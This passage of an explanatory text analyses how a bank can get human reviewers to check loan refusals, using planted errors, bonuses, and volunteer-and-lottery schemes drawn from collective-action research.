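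Suppose finding and copying this figure takes five of the twenty minutes. A reviewer who skips the check must still spend those five minutes, so skipping saves her only 1.5 instead of 2. The unchecked share then falls from 8.9% to 5.8%, without any penalty. The extra typing slightly burdens careful reviewers, and careless ones may defeat the purpose by getting the figure from a colleague.

Even an honest record shows only that a reviewer looked at the payslip. To test whether she would notice a mismatch, the bank can add invented applicants whose refusals it knows to be wrong and score her on whether she objects. Suppose 5% of files contain a planted error, a check finds 60% of them, and the bank pays a bonus for each one found. Checking a file then earns an average of 0.05 × 0.6, or 3%, of the bonus, so a bonus of 67 covers the cost of 2 whether or not her colleagues check.

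The bonus doesn't have to grow as the AI improves, because the bank decides how many errors to plant. A fine of 67 for each missed planted error would give the same incentive, but even a diligent reviewer would pay an average of 1.33 per file, since she misses 40% of the planted errors.

The bank can also use planted errors to measure how good its checks are, which it can't do with real errors while nobody knows how many have escaped. If Ana finds 60 of 100 planted errors, her true detection rate is probably between 50% and 70%. If Ben misses mostly the same 40, adding him to her files catches few extra errors. At 40 files a day, Ana would need 50 working days to see 100 planted errors.

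The bank has to score each reviewer separately. If it scores the panel as a whole, one reviewer's catch counts for everyone and the volunteer's dilemma returns. Planting errors in 5% of files also means that one check in twenty goes to an applicant who doesn't exist. If reviewers learn to recognise the invented applicants, perhaps because their incomes are round numbers, they can check only those files and the scheme fails. Reviewers who practise on last year's mistakes may also overlook new kinds of error.

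### Asking for volunteers

Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Organizing for Collective Action*, study how much a group gains from organising when it can't pay or force its members to act. In their simplest scheme, a *volunteer-based organisation*, all members report whether they are willing to act. If too few are willing, nobody acts. Otherwise, a random draw picks as many willing members as the task needs.

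This scheme is better than an unorganised group because nobody acts in vain, nobody duplicates work, and more people are willing to take part, since they may not have to do anything. A reviewer picked in the draw has good reason to keep her word because she knows nobody else will check.

With the bank's numbers, each reviewer volunteers for 69% of files and nobody volunteers for 2.8%, whereas unorganised reviewers leave 8.9% unchecked. The scheme works like the lottery among volunteers that Weesie and Franzen compared with cost sharing. But drawing lots among all three reviewers leaves no file unchecked, so the bank gains from asking for volunteers only if some reviewers would refuse the work.

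Battaglini and Palfrey show that picking a reviewer at random always gets the file checked if the benefit of a check is at least as large as the highest possible cost of checking. Otherwise, the draw may pick somebody who would rather not check the file. The next table compares the schemes for three reviewers when the bank can't force anybody to check. In the last two rows, only the reviewer knows her own cost.

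| Cost of a check (benefit 10) | Unorganised | One drawn from all three | One drawn from volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 8.9% unchecked | 0% | 2.8% |
| Anywhere from 0 to 10 | 24% | 0% | 15% |
| Anywhere from 0 to 20 | 39% | 50% | 31% |

In the last row, half the plain draws pick someone for whom a check costs more than 10, so the lot does worse than no organisation. Asking for volunteers helps because people with costs that high rule themselves out. It still falls well short of what is possible, since all three reviewers have costs above 10 on only 12.5% of files. In the middle row, the plain lot leaves no files unchecked, but a check costs 5 on average, compared with 2.3 when the reviewers volunteer. A bank, unlike a protest movement, can also order the person drawn to do the work.

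Battaglini and Palfrey suggest that splitting a task finely enough can make everyone willing to do a share. In their model the group succeeds only if every piece is done, so each piece is worth the whole benefit to the person responsible for it. Splitting a file among reviewers doesn't have this effect, because checking a third of the file catches only the errors in that third, so the value of the check shrinks along with the effort it takes.

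Their main results concern tasks that need more than one person, where organising can make a large difference. In one example, the task needs about 9% of the members in a group of 200 and about 5% in a group of 10,000. Groups of 200 or more have no chance of success without an organisation, but with volunteers and a draw, even groups of more than 10,000 succeed over 20% of the time. The advantage disappears only as the group grows without limit.

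For the bank, the comparable case is a rule that two reviewers must check each file. With three reviewers and a cost ratio of 0.2, an unorganised panel makes fewer than two checks on 3.5% of files at best, and asking for volunteers lowers this to 1.7%. It also removes the tipping point of 11%, the checking rate below which reviewers in an unorganised panel eventually stop checking. Volunteering recovers from any rate above zero because a volunteer whom nobody joins doesn't have to check.

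If no reviewer volunteers for a file, the bank finds out before the letter goes out and could draw one of the three by lot. But if the work is equally burdensome for all three and they expect the draw, none of them will volunteer. A reviewer who declines has at most a one-in-three chance of getting the work, while one who volunteers when nobody else does is certain to get it. The bank would then assign every file by lot. To get reviewers to volunteer, it would have to be willing to send out unread the 2.8% of refusals that nobody volunteers for.
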